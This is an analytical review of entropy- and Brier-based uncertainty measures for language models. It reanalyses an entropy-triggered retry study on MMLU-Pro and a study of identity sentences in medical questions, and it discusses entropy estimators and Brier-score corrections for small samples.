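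Their alternative is to run a model over a written solution to a problem and record its probabilities at every token. One measure they compute is the entropy of the next-token distribution divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is normalised entropy over the whole vocabulary instead of the answer options. They tested the method on 18 reasoning models and six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge, and predicted how the models would rank on benchmarks not used to choose the measures. The average log score on ordinary web text had a rank correlation of 0.36 with accuracy. The best single measure from the written solutions reached 0.54, and a weighted combination of all 80 measures reached 0.81. With only three measures, the correlation was 0.78, and entropy was among those the procedure selected most often.

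## Using entropy to decide when a model should answer again: DeepSeek-v3.2 on MMLU-Pro

Computing entropy doesn't require an answer key, so a developer can do it while a model is in use. The developer could save computation by having the model answer every question once, then make a second, more careful attempt only at the questions where entropy was high.

In *Reinforcement Inference*, Sun (2026) tested this idea on DeepSeek-v3.2, an open-weight model from late 2025. The method involves no training, despite its name. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024, *MMLU-Pro*) built it by removing easy and faulty questions, adding new science problems, and having GPT-4-Turbo write extra wrong options. It has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Most have ten options, but 17% have fewer, and the average is 9.47.

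### The procedure and its results

The procedure has four steps.

1. The model answers at temperature zero, writing out its working and an option letter. The program looks up the probabilities of the option letters and rescales them to sum to one.
2. The program computes the entropy and the top-option probability.
3. If the entropy is at most 0.8 and the top-option probability is at least 0.6, the first answer stands.
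4. Otherwise the model gets the question again, together with its whole first reply and an instruction to discard that answer and start afresh because its entropy was high. The second answer is final.

With ten options, an entropy of 0.8 is a normalised entropy of 0.35. The instruction does not reveal whether the first answer was right.

| | Questions asked again | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0 | 60.72% |
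| Second attempt when uncertain | 7,347 (61.06%) | 84.03% |
| Second attempt on every question | 12,032 (100%) | 84.35% |

When the model answered the 7,347 flagged questions again, 2,912 wrong answers became right and 107 right answers became wrong. It had already answered 89.11% of the other questions correctly, and asking those again added only about 38 right answers. Repeating the flagged questions raised accuracy by 23.3 points, while repeating the same number chosen at random would have raised it by about 14.4 points on average.

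A high error rate is not enough to make a second attempt worthwhile. If a fraction a of the flagged answers are right, and a second attempt fixes a fraction f of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction h of the right ones, the change in accuracy on those questions is

(1 − a)f − ah

For DeepSeek-v3.2, a was 0.43, f was 0.69 and h was 0.03, which gives a gain of 38 points. Entropy can indicate that a is low, but f depends on whether the model can correct itself.

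Sun also tried the second-attempt instruction in a single attempt, with no earlier reply. Accuracy was lower than with the ordinary prompt, and Sun concludes that encouragement to think step by step does not explain the gains. But the instruction told the model to discard an answer it had never given, which may itself have lowered accuracy. A plain request to reason carefully would have been a better comparison.

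### Other models and another test

Sun repeated the experiment on three more models, with an entropy threshold of 1.3 and a top-option threshold of 0.4. The models were DeepSeek-v3.2-Reasoner, which writes long reasoning before it answers, and two open-weight Qwen3 models of different sizes. The last column below shows the number of second attempts divided by the net number of right answers they added.

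| Model | Asked again | Accuracy on those questions | Overall accuracy | Attempts per added right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 61.06% | 42.62% → 80.79% | 60.72% → 84.03% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-Reasoner | 20.96% | 31.68% → 44.61% | 75.99% → 78.70% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 57.50% | 73.41% → 74.94% | 76.37% → 77.25% | 65 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65.24% | 77.78% → 79.53% | 81.44% → 82.58% | 57 |

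The method barely helped the Qwen models. Most of their flagged answers were already right, and accuracy on the unflagged questions was only somewhat higher, at about 80% for the smaller model and 88% for the larger. Sun suggests that MMLU-Pro may have been in these models' training data, or that they may have had less room to improve.

The last experiment moved the threshold to the four-option questions of the original MMLU. Sun kept the normalised entropy the same:

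1.3 / ln 10 = 0.565, and 0.565 × ln 4 = 0.78

The top-option threshold stayed at 0.4. Accuracy on 14,042 questions rose from 91.134% to 91.184%, a net gain of seven correct answers. Accuracy rose in 16 of the 57 subjects and fell in 11.

That tiny gain is weak evidence about whether the conversion works. With 91% of answers already right, no threshold could have added much, and the results table doesn't include the share of questions asked again or results for any other threshold. The two thresholds also select different patterns of uncertainty, because even after dividing by ln K, an equal split between a fixed number of options has a different entropy when the question lists more options. A model that splits its probability equally between three options has a normalised entropy of 0.48 if the question lists ten options and 0.79 if it lists four, so it falls below the threshold on MMLU-Pro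 and above it on MMLU. A developer with some labelled questions from the new test could avoid the conversion by using them to choose a threshold.

### Averages that agree to six digits

Sun published the mean entropy, top-option probability, Brier score and log score separately for right and wrong answers. The means for right answers match in a way that ordinary answer distributions would not produce.

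| Right answers only | First attempt | After second attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.844456 | 0.940312 |
| Mean log score | 0.844456 | 0.940312 |
| 1 − mean top-option probability | 0.446196 | 0.460776 |
| Mean Brier score | 0.446196 | 0.460776 |

The standard deviations also match to six digits. For comparison, the distribution (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05) with the first option correct has an entropy of 0.87, a log score of 0.36 and a Brier score of 0.135. One minus its top-option probability is 0.30.

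Both matches follow if every distribution is flat, meaning that some number m of the options share the probability equally and the rest have none. The top-option probability is then 1/m, and the entropy is ln m. If the correct option is among the m, the log score is also ln m, and the Brier score is 1 − 1/m, as for equal probabilities on a question with m options. This Brier score equals one minus the top-option probability.

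If the right answer is always the top option, as it should be when the model picks its most probable letter, the averages can match exactly only if every distribution is flat, meaning that each option has either the top probability, M, or zero. The log score of a right answer is −ln M. Entropy is a weighted average of −ln pₖ over the options, and no pₖ exceeds M, so the entropy is at least −ln M, with equality only for a flat distribution. Similarly, the Brier score is 1 − 2M + Σpₖ², and the sum of squares is at most M, so the score is at most 1 − M, with equality under the same condition. Each of these differences has the same sign on every question, so they can't cancel out in the averages. Averages that agree to six digits therefore leave almost no room for distributions that aren't flat.

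The wrong answers fit as well. With a flat distribution, the Brier score of a wrong answer is 1 + 1/m if the correct option has no probability and 1 − 1/m if it shares in the tie. Its distance from 1 is the top-option probability in both cases, so the two quantities must have the same mean square. A mean square is the squared standard deviation plus the squared mean, which the published figures supply:

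Brier score minus 1: 0.322060² + (0.965031 − 1)² = 0.104945

Top-option probability: 0.206929² + 0.249250² = 0.104945

After the second attempts, both calculations give 0.282995.

The paper mentions a formula that could explain why entropy matches the log score, but not why it matches the Brier score, which is unrelated to the formula, or the pattern in the next set of figures. In defining entropy, Sun notes that it equals −log of the top probability when that probability is 1, which is true because both are then zero. If the program used that formula for every question, entropy and log score would agree for right answers whatever the distributions looked like.

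### Sixteen pairs of thresholds and three rates

To see how much the thresholds mattered, Sun tried 16 pairs, combining entropy thresholds of 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 with top-option thresholds of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The 16 runs had only three rates of asking again: 52.80%, 61.06% and 76.31%. With 12,032 ordinary distributions, nearly every change of threshold should change whether the model is asked again on at least a few questions.

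This is exactly what flat distributions would produce, because their entropy can take only a few values. The table shows which threshold pairs would flag each kind of tie. Each share is the difference between two published rates.

| Options sharing the probability | Entropy | Top-option probability | Threshold pairs that flag the question | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | None | 23.69% |
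| 2 | 0.693 | 0.50 | The 4 with a top-option threshold of 0.6 | 15.25% |
| 3 | 1.099 | 0.33 | All but (1.1, 0.3) and (1.3, 0.3) | 8.26% |
| 4 or more | 1.386 or more | 0.25 or less | All 16 | 52.80% |

The predictions are correct for all 16 pairs, including a close case. A three-way tie has an entropy of 1.099, just below the entropy threshold of 1.1, and the rate drops at that threshold when the top-option threshold is 0.3.

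The published overall means are also consistent with this. Subtracting the contribution of the first three rows leaves the last group with a mean top-option probability of 0.177 and a mean entropy of 1.76. Both values fall between those for a five-way tie and a six-way tie.

The sweep also conflicts with the main result. Sun gives the main thresholds as 0.8 for entropy and 0.6 for top-option probability. With a top-option threshold of 0.6, the rate in the sweep was 76.31% at entropy thresholds of both 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the entropy threshold cannot increase the number of flagged questions, so the rate at 0.8 must also be 76.31%, but the published rate is 61.06%. Another passage in the paper gives the main thresholds as 1.3 and 0.4, which produce 61.06% in the sweep, so the main run probably used those.

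If the distributions are flat, the ten runs that asked 61.06% of the questions again all repeated the same 7,347 questions. Their accuracies ranged from 84.04% to 84.25%, even though the temperature was zero. Differences of about 0.2 points are therefore noise between runs, and the advantage of asking every question again, 0.32 points, is not much larger.

### What the entropy may have measured

These calculations use only published averages, so they cannot identify the fault in the program. The figures look as though some step counted option letters and gave each one it found an equal probability. The "entropy" would then be the logarithm of the number of letters found.

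The low top-option probabilities are another reason for doubt. Because the model wrote out its working first, the probability of the letter should have been close to one, but Sun's mean top-option probability was 0.43. When every question got a second attempt, accuracy reached 84%, but the mean top-option probability was only 0.45 and mean entropy rose slightly, from 1.13 to 1.17. If these figures were accurate, DeepSeek-v3.2 would be extremely underconfident, whereas most chat models are overconfident.

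Sun's program flagged over 98% of questions in history and law but 38% in physics and 25% in business. A count of letters would explain these differences. A reply to a history or law question may go through the options and name many letters, while a physics calculation may name only the letter of its final answer.

Placeholders are another possible source of equal probabilities. *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, a reference page for a Java library, describes a value of −9999.0 that stands in for the log-probability of any token outside the 20 most likely. A program that treated this value as a real log-probability could give several unlisted letters equal probabilities. This less readily explains why there are so many ties between just two or three options.

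When the first answer was wrong, the correct option often had some probability, which Sun takes as a sign of latent knowledge. The published averages imply that, for wrong answers with flat distributions, the correct option had a mean probability of 0.142. Its probability on any one question could be at most 0.5, because the chosen option had an equal share, so it must have been one of the tied options in at least 28% of these errors. If the program merely counted letters, this means only that the correct letter was among those it found.

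The figures for DeepSeek-v3.2-Reasoner have a different problem, because the published mean entropy of 0.2456 is too low for the mean top-option probability of 0.7546. Entropy is never less than −ln M, where M is the top option's probability, so mean entropy must be at least −ln 0.7546, or about 0.282. At least some of the numbers therefore cannot come from probability distributions. The program may have recorded zero for both measures when it found no answer letter. DeepSeek's *Reasoning Model* says that the limit on a reply's length includes the written reasoning, so Sun's limit of 4,000 tokens could have cut off some replies before the answer. The same documentation lists log-probabilities as unsupported for this model, so the source of Sun's probabilities is unclear.

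### The low accuracy of the first attempt

First-attempt scores were lowest in subjects where language models are usually fairly strong. The table compares them with those Wang and colleagues published in 2024 for GPT-4o, an older model, which was given five worked examples in its prompt.

| Subject | Flagged | First attempt | After second attempts | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.03% | 77.29% | 88.99% | 74.7% |
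| Engineering | 58.82% | 75.44% | 80.08% | 55.0% |
| Psychology | 80.08% | 40.48% | 83.08% | 79.2% |
| Law | 98.37% | 16.26% | 66.30% | 51.0% |
| History | 99.48% | 14.44% | 74.54% | 70.1% |

Random guessing would get a little over 10%. On the history questions, DeepSeek-v3.2's first attempt scored below Gemma-2B, a very small model that got 15.4%, and far below DeepSeek-V2-Chat, an earlier DeepSeek model that got 45.3%. Yet in Sun's transfer experiment, DeepSeek-v3.2 got 91% on MMLU, the source of many MMLU-Pro questions.

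A fault in answer extraction would explain this. When a model writes a long reply, a program has to find the chosen letter in it. Wang and colleagues' program searches for phrases such as "answer is (C)" and picks an option at random if two such searches fail. If a program usually failed on history replies, or took the first letter mentioned, the measured score would be close to chance however accurate the model's answers were.

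A lack of reasoning in the first replies is a less convincing explanation. Wang and colleagues found that written reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 19 points, so very short first replies could have lowered DeepSeek-v3.2's accuracy a lot. But the drop should then have been largest in physics and engineering, which need calculation, and smallest in history, which mostly needs knowledge.

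DeepSeek's own results also suggest that 60.72% is too low. Its model card for V3.1 gives MMLU-Pro accuracies of 83.7% for that model without extended reasoning and 81.2% for an earlier version of V3. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), gives 85.0% for V3.2 with extended reasoning. Test conditions differ, but the second attempts seem to have raised the model's accuracy to roughly what closely related models reach in one attempt.

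An extraction fault would also explain why second attempts worked so well. The second prompt contained the whole first reply, so if that reply had reached the correct answer but the program recorded another letter, the model could raise its score by restating the same answer more clearly. The prompt-only run had no earlier reply to draw on, and it did not improve. The Qwen3 30B results also fit this explanation. Qwen reports 78.4% accuracy on the model card for what is probably the same version, close to the 76.37% of Sun's first attempt, which suggests that few correct answers were lost. A second attempt added less than a percentage point.

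Anyone with the saved replies could test this by running a different extraction program on the first attempts. If accuracy in history rose from 14% to around 70%, most of the gain from second attempts would be an artefact of the original extraction program.

### Which conclusions survive

The subject totals add up to the published overall figures for accuracy and for questions asked again, so the counts are sound and the recorded answers did improve by 23 points. The entropy trigger also selected the questions on which a second attempt changed the recorded answer, and it used fewer calls than asking every question twice.

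Sun attributes many first-attempt errors to the model committing to an answer too early while it was uncertain. The published figures do not support this interpretation, because the entropy probably did not measure uncertainty and the errors may not have been the model's. For the same reasons, the thresholds of 0.8 or 1.3 are not useful to anyone who computes entropy from real answer distributions, and the mean Brier and log scores should not be compared with those of other studies.

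The general idea remains plausible, but other studies give it mixed support. *REWIND* (2026) measured the entropy of every token in 20 written solutions to each of 500 questions. Mean token entropy separated wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.746. Wrong solutions also tended to have higher entropy on questions that the model usually got right, so high entropy may mark the errors that another attempt can fix.

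*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a more direct test that prompted models to reconsider their first answers. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics problems, first-attempt entropy had only a small and statistically insignificant association with success on the second attempt, after controlling for whether the first was correct.

Neither of these results concerns entropy over listed options, but *Second Guess* (2026) comes closer. Its method asks small models multiple-choice questions a second time with an altered prompt, and treats abstentions and changed answers as signs of uncertainty. The paper compares this method with entropy thresholds. For fine-tuned models, wrong answers fell from about 32% of all questions to 17%, while accuracy on the questions they answered rose from 68% to 75%. Much of the drop in errors therefore came from withholding answers,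 which a method that must always answer can't do.

### Checks on reported scores

A reader can find most of the problems in Sun's tables without the data or the code. The same checks work for any study that reports entropy or Brier scores.

- Mean entropy should be at least −ln of the mean top-option probability. A lower value means that some of the numbers are not valid distributions, perhaps because missing answers became zeros.
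- For right answers, the mean log score should be below the mean entropy, and the mean Brier score below one minus the mean top-option probability. Equality means that the distributions are flat. That can happen legitimately if nearly every answer has a probability of one, but then entropy should be close to zero.
- A histogram of top-option probabilities should not consist of spikes at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The exception is a study that estimates probabilities by counting a few repeated answers.
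- A stricter threshold should never flag fewer questions, and small changes of threshold should produce small changes in the number flagged.
- First-attempt accuracy should be close to the developer's published score under similar conditions, and no subject should be near chance without a reason.
- The number of options should come from each question. Dividing by ln 10 throughout MMLU-Pro gives a four-option question a maximum normalised entropy of 0.60 instead of 1.

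Answer extraction needs a separate check, which only the evaluators can run. *ABCD* (2026) tabulates how often each search pattern found an answer on MMLU-Pro, and how often all of them failed, for every model tested. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), the evaluators searched each reply with a series of patterns and then also had a small language model extract the letter. When two methods disagree on many replies, someone should read a sample before drawing conclusions about the model.

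A study of second attempts also needs two comparisons that Sun did not report: a single attempt with a plain request for careful reasoning, and second attempts on an equal number of randomly chosen questions.

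## Medical questions with an added patient identity: measures computed from repeated answers

In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested whether mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion affects how language models answer medical questions. They counted each model's answers over repeated runs. They studied confidence as well as accuracy because a hospital might let a model handle the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to a doctor. This arrangement fails if the confidence is less reliable for some patients than for others.

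### One added sentence

The researchers took 2,364 four-option questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes an adult patient and then asks, for example, what the most likely diagnosis is. Just before that final sentence, the researchers inserted one about the patient's identity, such as "The patient is Catholic." The inserted sentence described the patient as heterosexual or homosexual, as Catholic, Muslim or atheist, or by both sexual orientation and religious identity. This added fact was not supposed to affect the answer.

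They tested nine models, including two adapted for medicine, OpenBioLLM-70B and Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B. The measurement had four steps.

1. The model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, giving only a letter. The options appeared in a new random order each time.
2. Each option's share of the ten answers became its probability.
3. The confidence was one minus the normalised entropy of these shares.
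4. The most frequent answer counted as the model's choice, and the chosen-answer Brier score compared the confidence with whether that choice was right.

Accuracy was computed from one answer picked at random from the ten, because a deployed system would normally give only one. The accuracy and the Brier score are therefore based on slightly different sets of answers.

The table shows how the two sentences about sexual orientation affected four of the models. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, and changes in the Brier score are relative to the original score.

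| Model | Accuracy | Heterosexual | Homosexual | Brier score | Heterosexual | Homosexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.31% | −1.74 | −2.92 | 0.08 | +13.6% | +29.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.44% | −2.65 | −7.21 | 0.10 | +13.5% | +32.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.43% | −1.40 | −3.05 | 0.12 | +9.0% | +10.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.21% | −0.80 | −1.35 | 0.07 | −1.6% | +6.0% |

Accuracy fell for all nine models when the added sentence said the patient was homosexual, and the drop was statistically significant for seven. It also fell for eight models when the sentence said the patient was heterosexual, though usually by less. Some of the drop may therefore come from putting any irrelevant sentence right before the question. The study didn't test this with a control sentence unrelated to identity.

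Replacing "homosexual" with "gay" gave similar results. Moving the identity information to the opening description of the patient reduced the fall in accuracy from 2.92 to 1.36 points for Llama-3.1-70B and from 7.21 to 3.50 points for OpenBioLLM-70B.

Combining orientation with religion had no consistent effect. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B lost 2.37 points for a homosexual patient, 1.10 for a Catholic patient and 5.58 for a patient who was both. OpenBioLLM-70B lost less for a homosexual Catholic (5.10 points) than for a homosexual patient of unstated religion.

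### Lost accuracy and lost calibration

Testoni and Calixto describe the results as a "calibration crisis", mainly because of the higher Brier scores. But a chosen-answer Brier score also rises when a model simply gets more questions wrong. Suppose a right answer with confidence c becomes wrong and the confidence stays the same. The score for that question changes from (1 − c)² to c², a rise of

c² − (1 − c)² = 2c − 1

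Llama-3.1-70B had an average confidence of 0.859. If the newly wrong answers had this average confidence and nothing else changed, each would add 0.718 to the sum of the Brier scores. A 2.92-percentage-point loss of accuracy would then raise the mean Brier score by 0.0292 × 0.718 = 0.021. The reported rise was 29.3% of 0.08, or about 0.023, so the lost accuracy could explain nearly all of it.

The next table repeats the calculation for all nine models when the patient is identified as homosexual. It also gives the changes in expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC, in percentage points, as reported in the paper's appendix.

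| Model | Rise expected from lost accuracy | Reported rise | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.001 | 0.009 | +1.91 | +0.49 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.017 | 0.009 | +1.91 | +1.05 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.012 | 0.030 | +3.57 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.005 | 0.010 | +0.81 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.006 | 0.010 | +1.02 | −0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.021 | 0.023 | +1.85 | −2.20 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.036 | 0.032 | +1.87 | −3.21 |
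| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.025 | 0.013 | +1.49 | −0.93 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.012 | 0.004 | +0.01 | +0.26 |

The expected rise is larger than the reported one for four models, so the assumption is too strong. A model's answer is more likely to change on a question where its confidence was already low, and a newly wrong answer with a confidence of 0.6 adds only 0.2.

Accuracy also depends on whether the model's most frequent answer or a single answer is scored. On the original questions, GPT-4.1-mini had an average confidence of 91.5% and an ECE of 9.8 points. The ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the most frequent answers, used for the Brier score, must have been right at least 81.6% of the time. Its single answers were right 78.4% of the time. The most frequent answers may also have lost less accuracy than the single answers when the researchers added the sentence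 about the patient's identity.

Murphy's decomposition gives a second estimate without assuming anything about the newly wrong answers. Its uncertainty term, accuracy × (1 − accuracy), rises by 0.019 for Llama-3.1-70B if we use the single-answer accuracies. Calibration and discrimination therefore again account for little of the change in Brier score.

The researchers noticed that confidence usually fell too, and argued that the higher Brier scores prove it did not fall enough. But a Brier score can rise without calibration getting worse. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer 84% confidence scores 0.134, and one that gives every answer 81% scores 0.154. The second model scores worse only because it is less accurate. In their appendix, the researchers say they don't treat the Brier score as a pure measure of calibration.

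In three of the four models in the first table, confidence fell at least three-quarters as much as accuracy. Confidence fell 2.56 points and accuracy 2.92 for Llama-3.1-70B, 1.27 and 1.35 for GPT-5.1, and 5.49 and 7.21 for OpenBioLLM-70B. For GPT-4.1-mini, confidence fell only 0.13 points while accuracy fell 3.05. The researchers rightly single this model out as worrying, because a rule that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor would send hardly any more of them despite the extra errors.

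ECE rose for every model, though negligibly for GPT-5.1, which suggests some loss of calibration. For Llama-3.1-70B it rose from 4.88 to 6.73 points. If the gap between confidence and accuracy were the same size in every bin, this rise would add only 0.0673² − 0.0488² = 0.002 to the Brier score. It could add more if a few bins had most of the error, because the Brier score squares the gaps. The best evidence for the researchers' claim comes from Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, because its ECE rose most and its loss of accuracy explains less than half of the increase in its Brier score.

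Discrimination got worse for six of the nine models, most of all for OpenBioLLM-70B, whose AUROC fell from 90.1% to 86.9%. That model's confidence became less useful for identifying answers that a doctor should check.

The appendix also reports results for four models using the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence. For Llama-3.1-70B, the Brier score rose by 23.5% from 0.11, an increase of about 0.026, compared with the 0.025 calculated from lost accuracy. Average confidence fell by only 1.42 points, about half the fall in accuracy, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 8.7 to 10.2 points. For OpenBioLLM-70B, the gap grew by 4.8 points. These figures support a real increase in overconfidence, though the accuracies come from the sampled answers. AUROC fell by 3.58 points for Llama-3.1-70B but only 0.48 for OpenBioLLM-70B, so the large loss of discrimination in OpenBioLLM-70B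 depends on how one measures its confidence.

Comparing the two orientation sentences with each other removes the effect of adding a sentence. For Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy was 1.18 points lower with the homosexual version, and the Brier score was about 0.013 higher. The lower accuracy would explain roughly 0.008 of that difference. The ECE was only 0.72 points higher, while the AUROC was 1.83 points lower, so weaker discrimination probably explains more of the rest than miscalibration does.

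### The same questions without options

To check whether the multiple-choice format caused their results, Testoni and Calixto removed the options and had three models answer in their own words. They used GPT-5-mini to rewrite the questions, group answers with the same medical meaning, and mark answers as right or wrong. An intensive care doctor independently judged 82 answers, and the doctor's judgements matched GPT-5-mini's on 89% of them.

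| Model | Accuracy | Change for homosexual patient | Brier score | Change for homosexual patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.12% | −3.56 points | 0.32 | −3.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.47% | −1.82 points | 0.38 | +1.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 69.25% | −3.81 points | 0.24 | +5.3% |

Accuracy therefore also fell without lettered options, and for GPT-5.1 it fell more than with them. The evidence that calibration worsened is much weaker. Llama-3.1-8B's Brier score improved, Qwen3-30B's barely changed, and GPT-5.1's rose by about 0.013, less than half the rise that its lost accuracy would produce at average confidence.

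One of GPT-5.1's mistakes illustrates the harm that concerns the researchers. In the original version of the question, the model correctly diagnosed kidney failure caused by cirrhosis of the liver. When the patient was described as homosexual, it instead diagnosed kidney disease caused by HIV, although nothing in the description supported this, and its confidence stayed high.

### Turning entropy into confidence

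The ECE and Brier results have a further problem, because one minus normalised entropy is not a probability of being right. Suppose a model gives an option 70% of its answers and each of the other three 10%. The normalised entropy is 0.68, so the confidence is 0.32. If the model is right on 70% of such questions, its shares are perfectly calibrated, but the expected Brier score is

0.7 × (1 − 0.32)² + 0.3 × 0.32² = 0.353

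Using the share of 0.70 as the confidence would give a score of 0.21. In general, if the top share t equals the chance of being right, using a different confidence c adds (c − t)² to the expected score. The table gives several examples for a model with calibrated shares.

| Shares of the answers | One minus normalised entropy | Brier score with top share | Brier score with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
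| (0.90, 0.10, 0, 0) | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.108 |
| (0.70, 0.30, 0, 0) | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.230 |
| (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.353 |
| (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.370 |

With four options, the entropy-based confidence never exceeds the top share, and equals it only when the answers are unanimous or split evenly between two options. The second and third rows have the same top share and the same chance of being right, but their Brier scores differ by 0.12. An added sentence could therefore raise the Brier score just by spreading a model's minority answers over more options.

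Language models tend to be overconfident, so a conversion that lowers every confidence can make them look better calibrated. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on the original medical questions was 84%, and its average confidence was 93% when computed from the letter probabilities and 86% when computed from entropy. The entropy figure is closer to the accuracy, but nothing in the formula makes the two match.

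Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, found even larger differences between methods when they gave the same model factual questions with no listed options. On questions with one correct answer, the model was right 48% of the time. Its average confidence was 51% when measured by agreement among repeated answers, 61% when converted from the entropy of answers grouped by meaning, and 92% when based on an entropy that used length-corrected probabilities. A calibration error computed from any of these confidences depends heavily on the conversion.

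Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, avoid the conversion by testing only the order of the uncertainty values. Under their "rank-calibration", answers with higher uncertainty should be less accurate on average. The error measure ranks answers by uncertainty and by the average correctness at each level of uncertainty, then compares each answer's two positions. It works equally well for entropy, which can be any positive number, and for a percentage. But a doctor cannot use it to check whether a confidence of 0.8 means that the model is right 80% of the time.

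An evaluator who needs the probability that an answer is correct can estimate it from repeated answers, using a conversion learned from data. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) takes the share of repeated answers that agree in meaning and converts it to a probability with isotonic regression. This method uses questions with known answers to find the best-fitting curve that never falls as the share rises. If answers with a share of 0.9 are right 75% of the time, it assigns them about 0.75. In the identity experiment, one could fit the curve on half of the original questions and apply it to both versions of the other half. Any new gap between confidence and accuracy would then come from the added sentence.

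The full Brier score is a simpler solution for lettered options because it uses the four shares without conversion.

### Entropy from ten answers

*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives an approximate formula for the error in an entropy estimated by counting, where K is the number of options and N the number of answers:

average error ≈ −(K − 1) / (2N)

With four options and ten answers, this bias is −3/20 = −0.15 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Dividing by ln 4 gives −0.11, so the method overstates confidence by roughly 11 percentage points.

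The usual remedy is the Miller–Madow correction, which *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) gives as

corrected entropy = estimated entropy + (m − 1) / (2N)

Here m is the number of options that received at least one answer. The table gives the exact averages over all possible sets of ten answers.

| True probabilities | True entropy | Average estimate | Average after correction |
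|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.39 | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

A model that guesses at random would thus have an average confidence of 0.12 instead of 0. In the second row, sampling raises the confidence from 0.32 to 0.45, which partly offsets the effect of the conversion. The error is smaller when one option dominates, so it does not cancel completely when the answers to two versions of a question disagree by different amounts.

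The correction recovers much of the missing entropy in the first two rows but little in the third, where the rare options usually receive no answers and so do not count towards m. Counting all four options would always add 0.15, which works better in the second row but lowers the confidence to 0.89 even when all ten answers agree. Either version can push the entropy above ln 4, and the evaluator should then cap it there.

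Unreadable answers make the problem worse, because the formula gives an error twice as large with five usable answers as with ten. The program found a letter in at least five of the ten answers on only 93.8% of questions for GPT-4.1-mini and 91.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

When models answer in their own words, nobody knows how many different answers are possible. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared entropy estimates from ten answers with estimates from 100 answers that also used the model's probabilities. The ordinary estimate from ten answers was too low on average. They tried a correction by Chao and Shen, developed for ecologists who have seen only some of the species in an area. It first estimates how much of the total probability the observed answers cover:

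coverage = 1 − (number of different answers seen exactly once) / N

The method then reduces the observed shares accordingly and gives extra weight to rare answers to account for answers that did not appear. McCabe and colleagues improved it by also using the similarity of the answers to estimate how many meanings were possible. For Llama-3.1-8B on biomedical questions, the mean squared error was 1.68 without correction, 1.06 with Chao and Shen's method and 0.80 with the improved version.

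These methods suit lettered questions less well because they ignore the known number of options. If ten answers split 7, 1, 1 and 1, three options appeared once each, so the estimated coverage is 0.7. Chao and Shen's formula then gives an entropy of 1.43 nats, which is above the maximum of 1.39 for four options.

In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) tested eight entropy estimators on samples of ten from 72 artificial distributions. Their own method had the lowest average error when there were more possible answers than samples. Otherwise, as with four options, the James–Stein estimator did particularly well. It moves the observed shares towards equal probabilities by an amount that depends on the data. No method removes the error entirely, because no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general.

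### The Brier score from ten answers, or from two

The full Brier score has an exact correction. Weather forecasters worked it out because they face the same problem: they run a weather model several times from slightly different starting conditions and use the share of runs that predict rain as its probability. With N independent answers, the expected score is too high by (1 − Σₖ pₖ²) / N, whichever option is correct. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, remove this inflation by using the observed shares p̂ₖ:

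corrected score = observed score − (1 − Σₖ p̂ₖ²) / (N − 1)

The divisor is N − 1 because the observed shares are, on average, slightly more concentrated than the true probabilities.

Without this correction, the score favours overconfident models, because it is inflated less when probabilities are concentrated. The Brier score is proper for stated probabilities but not for shares from a small sample. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* gives the example of an event that happens 25% of the time. With two runs, the forecasting system with the best expected score never predicts the event. With four runs, the best system predicts it with a probability of 0.17, and with eight runs 0.21. With the corrected score, the best probability is 25% for any number of runs above one.

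Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, use the same idea with only two answers per question. Their experimental language model predicts several tokens at once in a compressed form and doesn't provide probabilities for them, so they needed a measure that works from samples alone. The Brier score can be written as

Brier score = 1 − 2p(correct) + Σₖ pₖ²

The last term is the chance that two independent answers agree. One can therefore estimate the score from two such answers as 1, minus 1 for each right answer, plus 1 if the two agree.

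| The two answers | Estimated Brier score |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0 |
| One right, one wrong | 0 |
| Both wrong and different | 1 |
| Both wrong and the same | 2 |

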